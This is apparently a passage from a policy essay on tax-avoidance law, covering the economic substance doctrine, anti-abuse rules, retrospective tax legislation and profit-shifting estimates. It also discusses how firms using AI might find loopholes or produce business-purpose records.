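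The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation. Liberty Global at first complied, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. A district judge struck down the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without inviting public comment, the same mistake that led courts to invalidate the IRS's early lists of tax schemes. But the judge then used a standard, the economic substance doctrine, to reject the refund.

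Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps had not changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to steps that followed the code exactly, especially common ones such as setting up a company or choosing how the tax system classifies it. In April 2026 two of the three appeal judges rejected this argument. They held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer applies the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, and they judged Project Soy as a whole. They reasoned that advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps.

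Judge Allison Eid dissented, objecting that the majority had given the government a "blank check". In Eid's view, the doctrine helps courts interpret words that refer to economic facts, such as "loss", "interest" or "reorganization". *Gregory* fits this account, because the judges had to decide whether a reorganization had really taken place. Eid would not apply the doctrine to a provision that depends only on form, such as one that lets a company choose its tax classification by ticking a box. The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2026, with three of its twelve judges dissenting.

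In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a micro-captive insurance case, the Tax Court had taken a position closer to Eid's. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the court treated the doctrine's relevance as a separate question from the two tests. The court still found the doctrine relevant and upheld the penalties.

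Eid's approach would be easier to predict and therefore easier to get around. An actor searching for loopholes could list every provision that depends only on form and build its schemes from those alone. The majority's approach would not reliably protect such schemes, but it requires judges to know what Congress intended. That was easy in this case because Liberty Global never argued that Congress wanted the result. It would be much harder with a gap that nobody in Congress had thought about. Because of Liberty Global's concessions, the court also never had to evaluate a manufactured business purpose. An actor with capable AI would probably concede nothing and supply a reason for every step.

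### General rules in Britain, Canada and tax treaties

The American purpose test requires taxpayers to show that they had a substantial reason besides tax. Other systems test whether tax was one of the main reasons. The difference matters when AI makes business reasons easy to produce, because a firm that adds a business reason to its file doesn't remove the tax reason.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, covers arrangements for which getting a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. Because that includes a lot of ordinary planning, the arrangement must also be "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. If most experts consider a plan unreasonable but a minority can defend it on sensible grounds, the rule does not apply. The tax authority, HMRC, has to prove abuse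 and must put the case to an independent panel before applying the rule.

This test protects honest taxpayers who relied on one of several defensible views. It also gives a clear target to an actor with AI, who can generate hundreds of arguments to find the one defensible view they need. The panel is a partial safeguard because its members assess the arguments themselves and can reject a view.

Many tax treaties now contain a principal purpose test. For example, a company in a country without a suitable treaty might lend money through a new subsidiary in a country that has one, to avoid tax on the interest. Officials can refuse the treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement. The company can keep the benefit if it shows that granting it accords with the object and purpose of the treaty.

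Canada strengthened its general anti-avoidance rule in 2024. The old rule did not apply if a transaction's primary purpose was a genuine one other than obtaining a tax benefit. The new rule applies if obtaining a tax benefit was one of the main purposes, although the government must still show a misuse or abuse of the law. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit and gave officials three more years to reassess, and a taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction. Under the old wording, a firm could argue that its primary purpose was commercial, and an AI could have written a strong business case to support that claim. The argument is much less useful now that tax need only be one of the main purposes.

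### How courts decide what the purpose was

Judges can't observe a purpose, so they infer it from documents, testimony and conduct. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025) sets out this evidence in unusual detail. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two micro-captives, small insurers whose premiums his businesses deducted from taxable income. An adviser introduced him to CIC Services, which later challenged the IRS's micro-captive regulation, and described him in an email as an "MD paying almost 2.5M in income taxes".

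Patel had already decided to form an insurer before anyone studied whether his businesses needed one. A lawyer then wrote a business plan giving commercial reasons for the insurer, which the court dismissed as a justification written after the decision. Patel's assistant asked by email for the maximum he could pay into the insurer, and the actuary changed the premiums on request. Over four years the businesses paid their own insurers just over $4.5 million. They also kept their ordinary commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

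The British Court of Appeal's *BlackRock HoldCo 5, LLC v HMRC* (2024) concerned a real acquisition. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors and put a company called LLC5 into the structure that acquired its American business. LLC5 paid tax in Britain, borrowed $4 billion from another BlackRock company and deducted the interest. If getting a tax advantage was one of a company's main purposes in taking a loan, British law denies such deductions to the extent that they result from that purpose.

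A director testified that the investment made commercial sense for LLC5, a BlackRock company, even without the tax relief. The first tribunal allowed the interest deductions in 2020, but BlackRock lost on appeal in 2022 and again in 2024 (City AM, *Blackrock fails appeal to cut tax bill on £10.8bn Barclays deal*). The Court of Appeal accepted that LLC5 had a commercial purpose as well as a tax purpose. It attributed all of the interest to the tax purpose because the group had no commercial need for LLC5 and had included it to produce deductions. Rhind (2024), in *Transfer pricing and unallowable purpose*, puts the lost deductions at £654 million and reads the judgment as a warning to groups that add tax structures to genuine deals.

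AI can easily improve the documents. Patel's business plan failed largely because it came too late, and an AI could prepare a feasibility study before anyone made a decision. Project Soy's planners called their target a "last day of year rule/mismatch" in their own papers, which an AI could have phrased more discreetly. Lawyers already tell honest clients to keep such records. For example, *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) advises taxpayers to document a genuine business purpose at the time of the transaction. A court may struggle to tell an honest client's records from ones an AI has made up.

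A court could also order the firm to produce its exchanges with the AI, unless legal privilege covers them. If a manager asked for the lowest possible tax bill on Monday and for commercial reasons on Tuesday, those requests would show the order of events as clearly as Patel's emails did. A careful firm would instead tell the AI from the start to compare structures on twenty factors, including tax.

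Testimony is harder to manufacture, because a witness faces cross-examination and prosecution for perjury. But directors may sincerely believe a false account. Suppose an AI compares 500 structures by their tax results and sends the board only the best one, with a memo about risk and financing. The directors approve it for the reasons in the memo and say so truthfully in court. *Unallowable purpose and corporate groups* (Elliott and Glover, 2024) says that British courts look for the subjective purpose of the company that took the loan, and no one on this company's board would have had a tax purpose.

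*BlackRock* suggests that a judge can ask why the structure contains a particular company or step, and what the group would have done without the tax benefit. An AI can write an answer, but the answer has to agree with facts outside the firm's control. For example, no memo could have changed what commercial insurers charged Patel. Judges can also check whether the promised benefits arrived. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that courts have rejected stated business benefits that the taxpayer did not obtain.

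Comparisons with outside prices work less well for unusual deals that have no market price. If AI designs a different transaction for every client, courts will find fewer comparable deals and depend more on the firm's own valuations.

### Whether the doctrines reduce avoidance

It is hard to measure how much avoidance these standards prevent. In 2010 Congress's tax economists forecast that section 7701(o) and its penalties would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years. Comparing avoidance before and after 2010 would be a poor test of the forecast, because the law changed for all US firms at once while the economy was recovering from a financial crisis. Preng and colleagues add that the IRS used the doctrine sparingly until 2022. A study of those years might find no effect only because the IRS rarely used the doctrine.

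Evidence from other countries has similar problems. China introduced a general anti-avoidance rule in 2008, but it cut its main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent at the same time, which also reduced the gain from avoidance. Counting court victories doesn't help much either, because a standard that deterred most schemes would leave few cases to win.

A more informative study could compare firms in regions where US appeals courts required both tests before 2010 with similar firms in regions where the courts required only one. Few firms would move their headquarters just to face a different test.

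The standard failed to deter some taxpayers. Liberty Global carried out its plan eight years after Congress enacted section 7701(o). Patel formed a second insurer after a relative who was a tax lawyer warned him that the IRS was paying more attention to such companies. Both may be exceptions, since taxpayers whom the standard deters don't appear in court.

### The complaint that nobody can predict them

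Business groups and their lawyers object that taxpayers cannot tell when these standards will apply. Alston & Bird (2026) warn that *Liberty Global* endangers planning that relies on the literal terms of detailed provisions, and add that the court gave no test for when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* points out that many innocent decisions are partly about tax. A pending case lends some support to this concern. In it, the IRS wants a 40 per cent penalty for a taxpayer who used the tax code's default treatment of sales with delayed payment.

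O'Reilly goes further and argues that the doctrine has no basis in economics, because a deal that makes money only after tax is not necessarily wasteful. On this view, judges have built a test from features that disreputable schemes happen to share. O'Reilly also cites the law professor Joseph Isenbergh, who could hardly think of a case that had permanently closed a gap and thought such doctrines mainly enriched tax lawyers.

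Defenders of the doctrines answer that tax rules need a backstop. A 2010 congressional report made this point, and the Tenth Circuit quoted it in ruling against Liberty Global. Daniel Shaviro and David Weisbach, whom O'Reilly quotes, call the doctrines rough ways to separate harmful schemes from real business. John Townsend, who had criticised the ruling against the IRS's lists, defends the majority in *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026), arguing that the 2010 Act only clarified a doctrine courts already applied.

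The reply is convincing for the worst schemes. The practitioner Peter Canellos observed that once a judge sees a transaction as a tax shelter, the taxpayer predictably loses. A firm that spends four days creating $4.8 billion of paper profits has little reason to be surprised. The reply is less convincing for deals like BlackRock's, which combined a genuine purchase with a tax structure and on which tribunals disagreed. Uncertainty in such cases also burdens small businesses more than firms that can forecast the rulings.

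In *Bridging Legal Doctrine and Data Science* (2026), Zofia Jagła proposes using machine learning to detect "artificial arrangements", the European Union's term for structures that courts may disregard as abuse. Jagła argues that vague criteria have led courts to apply the doctrine inconsistently, and that computational methods could help where legislators have not clarified the law.

Inconsistent decisions make poor training data for such a program. If courts have treated similar arrangements differently, the program may average their views or learn to tell the courts apart. Its training data would also include only the arrangements that officials found and challenged. Firms could also probe it, as they could a program that issues microdirectives. The program would be harder to fool if it relied on how money moved between companies and how long each company lasted, and gave little weight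 to stated reasons. Such a program would have flagged Averill, which existed for less than a week. A firm could respond by keeping a similar company open for a year, though it would have to pay to run a company it doesn't need. Officials would therefore do better to use the program to choose whom to audit and leave the finding of abuse to a court.

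## The record of retrospective tax laws

Courts can use the economic substance doctrine to defeat a new scheme without any new law, but some schemes survive it. The legislature can then pass a retrospective law, which changes the legal effect of things people did before it was passed. In tax, this usually means closing a loophole from an earlier date and collecting the tax people have saved since then.

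The threat of a retrospective tax law makes a loophole less valuable. Suppose a loophole costs a firm 5 million to find and saves it 10 million a year for three years, until the legislature closes it. If the closure applies only to the future, the firm gains 25 million. If it applies from the first day the firm used the loophole, the firm repays the 30 million and loses the 5 million it spent searching. Searching is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of full retrospective closure is above about 83 per cent.

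If AI cuts the cost of the search to 0.1 million, the chance that the legislature closes the loophole retrospectively must exceed 99.6 per cent to deter the firm. No legislature closes loopholes that reliably, and the firm loses only the cost of the search if the loophole is closed. The law must therefore also impose a penalty when it closes the loophole.

| Chance of full retrospective closure | Penalty needed if the search costs 5 million | Penalty needed if the search costs 0.1 million |
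|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 million | 29.8 million |
| 80% | 1.25 million | 7.4 million |
| 95% | None | 1.5 million |

The legislature would have to enact the penalty before anyone used the loophole. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, and the European Court of Human Rights treats some tax penalties as criminal. A penalty for failing to report a scheme avoids this problem, because the duty to report already exists when the firm acts.

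How far back the law applies also matters. If the legislature acts after three years but can apply the law to only the last of them, the firm keeps 20 million even when the loophole is certain to be closed.

### British warnings and backdated laws

In his April 1978 Budget speech, the British Chancellor, Denis Healey, complained that advisers moved on to selling a new artificial tax scheme as soon as officials detected the last one. According to Hansard (1978), he proposed to cancel schemes involving partnerships that traded commodity futures, with effect from April 1976, a date before the government had announced that it would legislate.

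The "Rees rules", named after Peter Rees, a Conservative MP who took part in that year's Finance Bill debates, set stricter conditions. Ministers should first give a precise warning about a scheme and then legislate promptly, and the new law may apply from the date of the warning. Taxpayers who follow the news then know which schemes are at risk. But officials can't describe a scheme precisely until they have discovered it, so its first users keep the tax they saved before the warning.

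Employers in Britain had been avoiding tax and National Insurance (social security contributions) by paying bonuses in gold bullion, diamonds and fine wines, and later through shares and specially created companies. In December 2004 the Paymaster General, Dawn Primarolo, warned that if new schemes of this kind appeared, "we will introduce legislation to close them down, where necessary from today" (Hansard (2004)).

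Parliament carried out the threat. The Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform's *Twelfth Report* explains that an act passed in July 2005 closed some share schemes from the date of the warning, and that a later bill allowed the government to backdate National Insurance to the same day. The warning was too general to satisfy the Rees rules. Dunne's *National Insurance Contributions Bill* quotes the Institute of Chartered Accountants, which doubted that anyone who read the warning could have expected what the bill contained.

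A better-known dispute began in 1987, when a court held that British residents in a Jersey partnership owed no British tax on its profits, because of a treaty meant to prevent double taxation. Parliament reversed the result retrospectively, but the new law covered only residents who were partners. Advisers got around it by designing a partnership whose partners were companies in the Isle of Man. Each company held its share of the profits in trust for a British client, who received the money as a beneficiary rather than a partner.

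*Huitson, R (on the application of) v Revenue and Customs* (Parker, 2010) describes how this worked for Robert Huitson, a computer consultant. The partnership sold his services to British customers and paid him up to £15,000 a year, on which he paid tax. The rest reached him through the trust. Over seven years he avoided £84,980 of income tax and paid tax at an average rate of 3.5 per cent. About 2,500 people were using similar arrangements by 2008, with £100 million of tax at stake.

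Section 58 of the Finance Act 2008 made such beneficiaries liable for past years as well as future ones. Huitson argued that this violated his right to property under the European Convention. Parker, the High Court judge, rejected the claim. He regarded the 1987 law as a clear signal that Parliament would act against such schemes, retrospectively if necessary. He added that honest consultants had to compete with people who paid 3.5 per cent in tax. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2011 that section 58 was not disproportionate (WLR Daily's *Regina (Huitson) v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2011)).

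Tax Research UK, citing a report in *The Times*, notes that 57 users told the court they couldn't repay the tax even by selling everything they owned.

In February 2012 the government closed a scheme in which Barclays bought back its own debt cheaply and claimed that the profit was not taxable. The new law applied from 1 December 2011, less than three months earlier. Barclays had reported the scheme to the tax authority, which shows how early disclosure can keep the retrospective period short. The tax lawyer Adam Craggs saw the new law as a sign that the government was still keen on retrospective legislation (Craggs, in *Retrospective legislation*).

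### The loan charge

The loan charge, announced in 2016 and enacted in 2017, reached back much further. It targeted schemes that paid people partly in "loans" they were not expected to repay. A typical contractor received about the minimum wage as salary and the rest as a tax-free loan. Promoters usually kept 15 to 20 per cent, according to *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025* (McCann, 2025), a report by a former tax inspector whom the government had asked to find a way to resolve the dispute.

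The charge added up all of a person's unpaid loans since 1999 and taxed them as income of a single year, 2018–19. Someone who had borrowed £15,000 a year for six years was taxed as if they had earned an extra £90,000 in one year, part of it at a higher rate than they would normally pay. The charge also overrode the time limits that protect other taxpayers. If two people had avoided the same amount of tax in 2011, one with a loan and the other by a different method, only the first might still owe it.

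The government had some grounds for saying that users had been warned. But the original charge covered loans made more than five years before the 2004 statement, and the tax authority, HMRC, had lost early cases on whether income tax was due. HMRC did not win the decisive case, against Rangers Football Club, until 2017. After Lord Morse carried out a first review of the charge in 2019, the government limited it to loans made since late 2010.

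About 45,000 people remained within the scope of the charge, and by 2025 about 32,000 of them still had unresolved cases. Their estimated liabilities totalled £1.7 billion. Many of these people were ordinary workers, including some low-paid National Health Service staff. McCann also reports that ten people had taken their own lives, wholly or partly because of the stress the charge caused. He thought strong action against the schemes was justified but that the charge had gone too far. He blamed HMRC's slow litigation and the promoters' misleading marketing as well as the users.

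The government accepted all but one of McCann's nine recommendations in November 2025. HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) promised to tax the loans in the years when people received them, drop late-payment interest and write off a further £5,000 for everyone, up to a total reduction of £70,000. The settlement scheme came into force in August 2026, and HMRC expects around a third of people to be able to settle without paying anything.

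The charge was poorly targeted as a deterrent because it fell on clients rather than on the promoters who designed and sold the schemes. A promoter who expects to keep the fee has little reason to care whether Parliament later cancels the tax saving. Closing loopholes retrospectively should work better against a firm that finds them with its own AI, because the same firm decides to use them, keeps the saving and faces the tax bill.

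### Whether warnings changed behaviour

The best evidence on the 2004 warning comes from HMRC's *Evaluation of Anti-Avoidance Announcement* (2009). It compared financial-sector staff whose employers were known to offer avoidance schemes with other staff in the sector. In 2004–05, dividend recipients in the first group paid 5.6 percentage points more of their income in tax than the comparison would predict. HMRC put the extra revenue at £110 million that year and £210 million the next, about two-thirds of the comparable forecast.

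However, the same people's tax rate had already risen by about five points in 2003–04, before the warning. Parliament had recently acted against the trusts that many of them used. When HMRC allowed for this trend, it found no additional effect of the warning. It argued that without the warning, people would have moved to new schemes and the earlier gains would have disappeared. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. New rules requiring promoters to disclose schemes had also taken effect four months before the warning.

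HMRC also examined the tax returns of 50 highly paid people, nearly all of whom had avoided tax at some point. After the warning, 16 stopped avoiding tax, 15 switched schemes and three started avoiding tax. Many of the 15 replaced an employer's scheme with a film or energy partnership they had joined themselves. The sample was too small and selective to represent taxpayers in general, but it suggests that the warning did not end avoidance even among people it was aimed at.

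The later history of loan schemes also suggests that the warning did not work, since contractors took them up in growing numbers from about 2005. Tax Research UK, a campaigning blog, nevertheless maintains that the warning worked where nothing else had. Case histories can't settle the disagreement, because people who heeded the warning rarely appear in them. A better test would use the reports that promoters must file to compare schemes that a warning covered with similar schemes that it didn't.

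An actor with capable AI would probably respond to a warning selectively. It could estimate how likely each loophole is to be closed and prefer those that cost the state too little to attract attention. This would be harder if many firms' systems found the same loophole, because the lost revenue would grow quickly and give the legislature more reason to act.

### Limits in American law and investment treaties

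The US Supreme Court allowed a retrospective tax law in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). A 1986 law had given estates a tax deduction for selling a company's shares to a plan that held them for the company's employees. Jerry Carlton, the executor of a woman's estate, bought $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its employee plan two days later for $10.6 million. The estate lost about $600,000 on the shares but saved about $2.5 million in tax.

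Congress had meant the deduction only for shares that people owned when they died. It had expected the deduction to reduce revenue by about $300 million over five years, but the loss could have reached $7 billion. In December 1987 Congress corrected the mistake retrospectively, and the Court upheld the correction even though Carlton had relied on the original wording. The Court required only that the retrospective law serve a legitimate purpose by rational means, and noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only slightly more than a year. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in a separate opinion that a much longer period would raise serious constitutional questions. American lawmakers therefore can't count on recovering the tax avoided through a loophole that stays hidden for a decade.

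India's experience shows that limits on retrospective tax laws can also come from outside a country's own law. In 2007 the British company Vodafone paid about $11 billion for control of an Indian mobile network. It bought a Cayman Islands company that held the stake indirectly, so no Indian shares changed hands. India demanded about $2 billion from Vodafone for tax on the seller's gain, saying Vodafone should have withheld the tax from the price. The Indian Supreme Court ruled for Vodafone in January 2012. Parliament then amended the law with effect from 1962, which made Vodafone liable for not withholding the tax in 2007.

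Vodafone took the dispute to arbitration under an investment treaty between India and the Netherlands, and won in September 2020. Three months later another tribunal awarded the British oil company Cairn Energy $1.2 billion plus interest over a tax demand based on the same amendment. Cairn began trying to seize Indian state property abroad. In August 2021 India withdrew the tax for transactions before the 2012 law and offered to refund what it had collected, without interest, if the companies dropped their claims.

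The Indian case shows that a retrospective tax law can cost a government money and lead to years of litigation. It is often cited as evidence that such laws frighten investors, but it can't show how much investment India lost, because many other things affected foreign companies' decisions in those years. Treaty protection favours foreign investors over local firms, so an actor searching for loopholes could route its investment through a country with a suitable treaty before using one.

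### Whether people should expect the law to change

The basic objection to retrospective taxes is that people can't obey a law that doesn't exist yet. *Retrospective Legislation* (Glaser, 2008) cites Adam Smith's principle that a tax should be certain and not arbitrary. The law firm Collyer Bristow calls retrospective taxation "a clear example of a breach of the rule of law". It quotes the Law Society of England and Wales, which supports discouraging tax avoidance, but not through measures that erode the rule of law.

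In 1977 the American tax scholar Michael Graetz replied to this kind of objection by questioning the line between retrospective and ordinary laws. If a government abolishes tax relief on mortgage interest from next year, the change applies only to the future, but it hurts people who already paid more for a house because of the relief. Graetz argued that people should expect tax laws to change and take that into account when they invest.

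In 1986 Kaplow extended the argument by comparing legal change to market risk. A firm that builds a factory accepts that demand for its product may fall. If the government promised to compensate the firm for any change in the law, it would have too little reason to avoid activities that lawmakers were likely to restrict, such as continuing to invest in a chemical it suspected was toxic. The argument is particularly strong for loopholes, since a legislature does not want to encourage investment in finding them.

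The argument for retrospective closure is weaker when people can't foresee the change. A nurse whose agency recommended a loan scheme had little chance of predicting the loan charge, whereas a firm with an AI that forecasts courts and legislatures can probably tell which loopholes Parliament would close if it knew about them. Retrospective closure is easier to justify against an actor that searches for loopholes than against most of the people affected by the loan charge. The argument also relies on governments using the power to improve the law. The Indian government used it after losing a court case, and a government with no limits on the power could use it against political opponents.

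Retrospective laws are also useful mainly where money can put things right. A firm that has saved 30 million in tax can repay it with interest, which leaves the public roughly where it would have been. If a firm releases a poison that the drafters of a pollution law forgot to list, a later statute can make it pay for the damage but can't bring back anyone who has died. Sometimes even the money can't be recovered. Many workers had spent their loans on living costs long before the tax bill arrived, and a multinational may have moved its savings to a country that won't help to collect the tax.

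## Data on profit shifting across borders

A multinational can arrange in advance to book profit in a low-tax country even though the activity that earned it took place elsewhere. Economists call this profit shifting.

Suppose a corporate group writes and sells software in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. It transfers the copyright to an affiliate in a country with a 2 per cent rate, and the operating company then pays the affiliate a royalty of 100 million a year. The operating company deducts the royalty, which cuts its tax by 25 million, and the affiliate pays 2 million in tax on it. The group saves 23 million a year, though its programmers, offices and customers have not moved.

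Most countries require affiliates to charge each other the price that unrelated firms would have agreed on. This rule works badly for royalties, because unrelated firms rarely sell each other the sole rights to a successful program, so officials often have little to check the group's valuation against. A country could refuse to allow a deduction for royalties, but doing so alone may drive away investment, so governments have tried to act together.

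### The OECD's project

In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20 governments started a project on "base erosion and profit shifting". The OECD published fifteen "actions" in October 2015.

Four of the actions deal with gaps between national laws: payments that one country lets a firm deduct and no country taxes, the taxation of foreign subsidiaries, excessive interest deductions, and special low-tax regimes. Another five are meant to tie profit to real activity through stricter rules on the prices affiliates charge each other, on when a firm has a taxable presence in a country, and on the abuse of treaties. The principal purpose test comes from the action on treaty abuse. Four concern information and disputes, including the mandatory disclosure of schemes. The remaining two are a study of the digital economy and a single treaty that amends many existing tax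 treaties.

One of the information actions created country-by-country reporting. A group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million must report its revenue, profit, tax, staff numbers and physical property in each country to tax authorities. An official can then see, for example, that a subsidiary with four employees booked a billion in profit. The report doesn't make the arrangement illegal, but it helps the official decide what to investigate.

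All these measures left the difference in tax rates in place. The global minimum tax, which governments agreed in 2021 and began to apply in 2024, reduces that difference. Groups above the same €750 million threshold should pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. In the royalty example, a top-up tax of 13 million raises the affiliate's tax to 15 million and cuts the saving from 23 million to 10 million.

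Three charges enforce the minimum in a fixed order, according to RSM's comparison of the rules. The low-tax country may collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by keeping its rate at 2 per cent for large groups, because another government will take the difference.

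### Carve-outs and the exemption for American groups

The minimum tax exempts a small amount of profit that reflects real activity. Once the higher transitional rates expire in 2033, the exempt amount will be 5 per cent of a group's payroll and physical assets in a country. If the affiliate has a payroll of 40 million and buildings worth 100 million, 7 million of its profit is exempt from the top-up, which raises the group's tax saving from 10 million to 10.9 million. An extra million of payroll would lower the top-up by only 6,500, so hardly any group would move staff for the exemption.

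The exemption for American groups is much larger. *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed* (Göbel and Behrens) reports that the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the project agreed on a "side-by-side system" on 5 January 2026. Groups with a US parent are exempt from the second and third charges for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, but still owe any top-up that a low-tax country collects itself (EY, 2026). According to Mayer Brown (2026), the package implements a political agreement that the G7 governments reached in June 2025 on the ground that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough. Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* notes that the text never mentions the United States and that any country with a suitable regime can qualify in principle. RSM reports that only the United States qualified when the agreement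 came out.

Unlike the global minimum, the American regime lets a group average its foreign taxes across countries, so a planner can use tax paid in a high-tax country to reduce the US charge on profit in a low-tax one. Suppose a US group has 100 million of profit in the royalty affiliate, taxed at 2 per cent, and another 100 million in the 25 per cent country. Its foreign taxes are 27 million. The US charge on the 200 million of foreign profit is 12.6 per cent, or 25.2 million. The group can set 90 per cent of its foreign taxes, or 24.3 million, against that charge, which leaves 0.9 million to pay. This calculation ignores a separate US minimum tax on very large companies.

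| Treatment of the 100 million royalty | Tax saved by shifting it |
|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 23 million |
| 15% minimum tax | 10 million |
| 15% minimum tax, with the exemption for payroll and assets | 10.9 million |
| US group, low-tax country collects no top-up | 22.1 million |
| US group, low-tax country collects the top-up | 10 million |

The result for a US group now depends mostly on whether the low-tax country collects the top-up. A haven that does not collect it can again offer American groups a low tax rate, because no other government will collect the top-up instead. A foreign group might also put a US company at the top of its structure to qualify, but this would expose all its foreign profits to US tax, and its shareholders might owe tax on the exchange of shares.

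### How much profit moves

Nobody can observe profit shifting directly, so researchers have to estimate what each country's profits would be without it. For its 2015 report the OECD estimated that governments lost between $100 billion and $240 billion a year, or 4 to 10 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue. The OECD used company accounts to measure how much the profits of subsidiaries vary with tax rates, allowing for differences between firms and countries, and then extrapolated to the whole world.

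The accounts miss most of the profit in question, because some havens have no public register and others don't require companies to publish their income. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) found that only 17 per cent of multinationals' global profits appeared in the accounts of identifiable subsidiaries in Orbis, the commercial database that such studies use. Apple made €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but the profits of all its subsidiaries in Orbis added up to €2 billion.

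Tørsløv and colleagues used national statistics on foreign-owned companies to compare profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens make about 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages, whereas foreign firms in Ireland make $8. If local firms in a haven make 35 cents per dollar of wages, foreign firms that pay $10 billion in wages there would normally make $3.5 billion in profit. If they book $80 billion, the other $76.5 billion needs an explanation.

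Part of the excess could be genuine, for example because foreign firms may own more machinery, but Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that this accounts for at most a tenth of the gap. In high-tax countries, multinationals earn slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local firms do, so the excess doesn't arise because multinationals are more profitable in general. The EU Tax Observatory's *The missing profits of nations* adds that local firms are about as profitable in havens as elsewhere, so havens don't seem to be unusually profitable places to do business.

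The preferred estimate is that multinationals shifted $616 billion of profits to tax havens in 2015, or 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries. The upper estimate is 43 per cent. US multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and others shifted about a quarter. A separate method, which looks for unusually large service exports and interest receipts within corporate groups, gave results of the same size.

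The 36 per cent figure is easy to misread because it leaves out purely domestic firms and the profits multinationals book at home. In *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, Forstater (2018) argues that the headline figure in an earlier version of the study, 40 per cent, suggests larger revenue gains than the study finds. If all the shifted profits returned to the countries they came from, domestic profits would rise by about 20 per cent in the high-tax countries of the European Union, 10 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in developing countries. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, $616 billion of profit would yield $154 billion in tax, which is well within the OECD's range.

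The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours lower taxes, criticised the early version for confusing ordinary competition between countries with evasion. It compared competition to rich New Yorkers moving to Florida, and evasion to people sheltering income in the Cayman Islands. The distinction is fair, and most profit shifting is avoidance, not evasion. But people who move to Florida have to live there, whereas a ratio of eight dollars of profit to one of wages suggests that much of the profit reached Ireland without the work that earned it.

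The underlying data are also disputed. The accounting scholars Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson showed that some US statistics count the same foreign profit more than once, first in the subsidiary that earned it and again in the holding companies above it, and that correcting this greatly reduces some estimates of lost US revenue. The worldwide estimate by Tørsløv and colleagues has independent support, at least for the United States. They put the profit shifted out of the country at $143 billion in 2015, and Guvenen and others, using different methods, put it at about $162 billion.

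### What changed after the reforms

*Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* (2022), by Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, extended the estimates to the years in which countries carried out the fifteen actions. The share of multinational profits going to havens stayed at about 37 per cent. Because multinational profits grew faster than other profits, governments' losses rose from 9 to 10 per cent of corporate tax revenue. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that 35 per cent of multinational profits, about $1 trillion, went to havens in 2022.

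The flat share doesn't prove that the reforms failed, because profit shifting had grown for four decades and might have kept growing without them. Wier and Zucman cannot observe what would have happened without the project. Their figures also end before the minimum tax began.

The 2017 US tax reform had a similarly modest effect. Javier Garcia-Bernardo, Petr Janský and Zucman found that American multinationals continued to book about half their foreign profits in havens. The share of their total profits booked in the United States rose by a few percentage points, largely because a handful of big companies moved intellectual property back there.

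Some evidence suggests that when a government restricts one method of shifting profit, firms switch to others. In *Substitution Across Methods of Profit Shifting* (2015), the economist Emily Saunders-Scott studied countries that limited interest deductions, making it harder for firms to shift profit through loans inside a group. She found signs that firms responded by shifting more through other means, such as the prices affiliates charge each other. A government that measured only interest payments would have overestimated its reform's success.

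In 2014 Ireland announced the end of the "Double Irish", the scheme that Fratrič's program rediscovered, but let existing users keep it until the end of 2020. Irish law also let companies deduct the cost of intellectual property they bought, including from their own affiliates abroad. Several multinationals moved valuable intellectual property to Ireland, and the country's measured output grew by about a quarter in 2015. Irish corporate tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to €23.8 billion in 2023.

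Much of the profit had thus moved from Bermuda to a country that taxes it and where the companies employ thousands of people, but it had not returned to the countries where the customers live. Google, which sent about €21.8 billion to Bermuda through a Dutch company in 2018, made a different choice and said it would license its technology from the United States. Closing a channel can therefore help even when the profit doesn't return to the customers' countries. How much it helps depends on the next-best channel, which an actor searching for loopholes will find sooner.

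### Searching every jurisdiction

A tax adviser planning a route for a royalty payment usually considers a few familiar countries. With 140 countries to choose from, there are 19,460 routes through two of them and nearly 2.7 million through three, and each new treaty or rate change alters some of those routes. A program that reads the laws itself could rank all the routes again after every change.

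Large multinationals already employ people to find ways to shift profit, so automated search might save them only a little more. It could matter more to smaller firms. If an offshore structure costs 1 million a year in advice and administration and saves 23 per cent of the profit shifted, a firm needs to shift about 4.3 million to break even. If AI cuts the cost to 50,000, the firm needs to shift only about 217,000. Most of the firms that would start to benefit have revenue far below €750 million, so neither country-by-country reporting nor the minimum tax applies to them.

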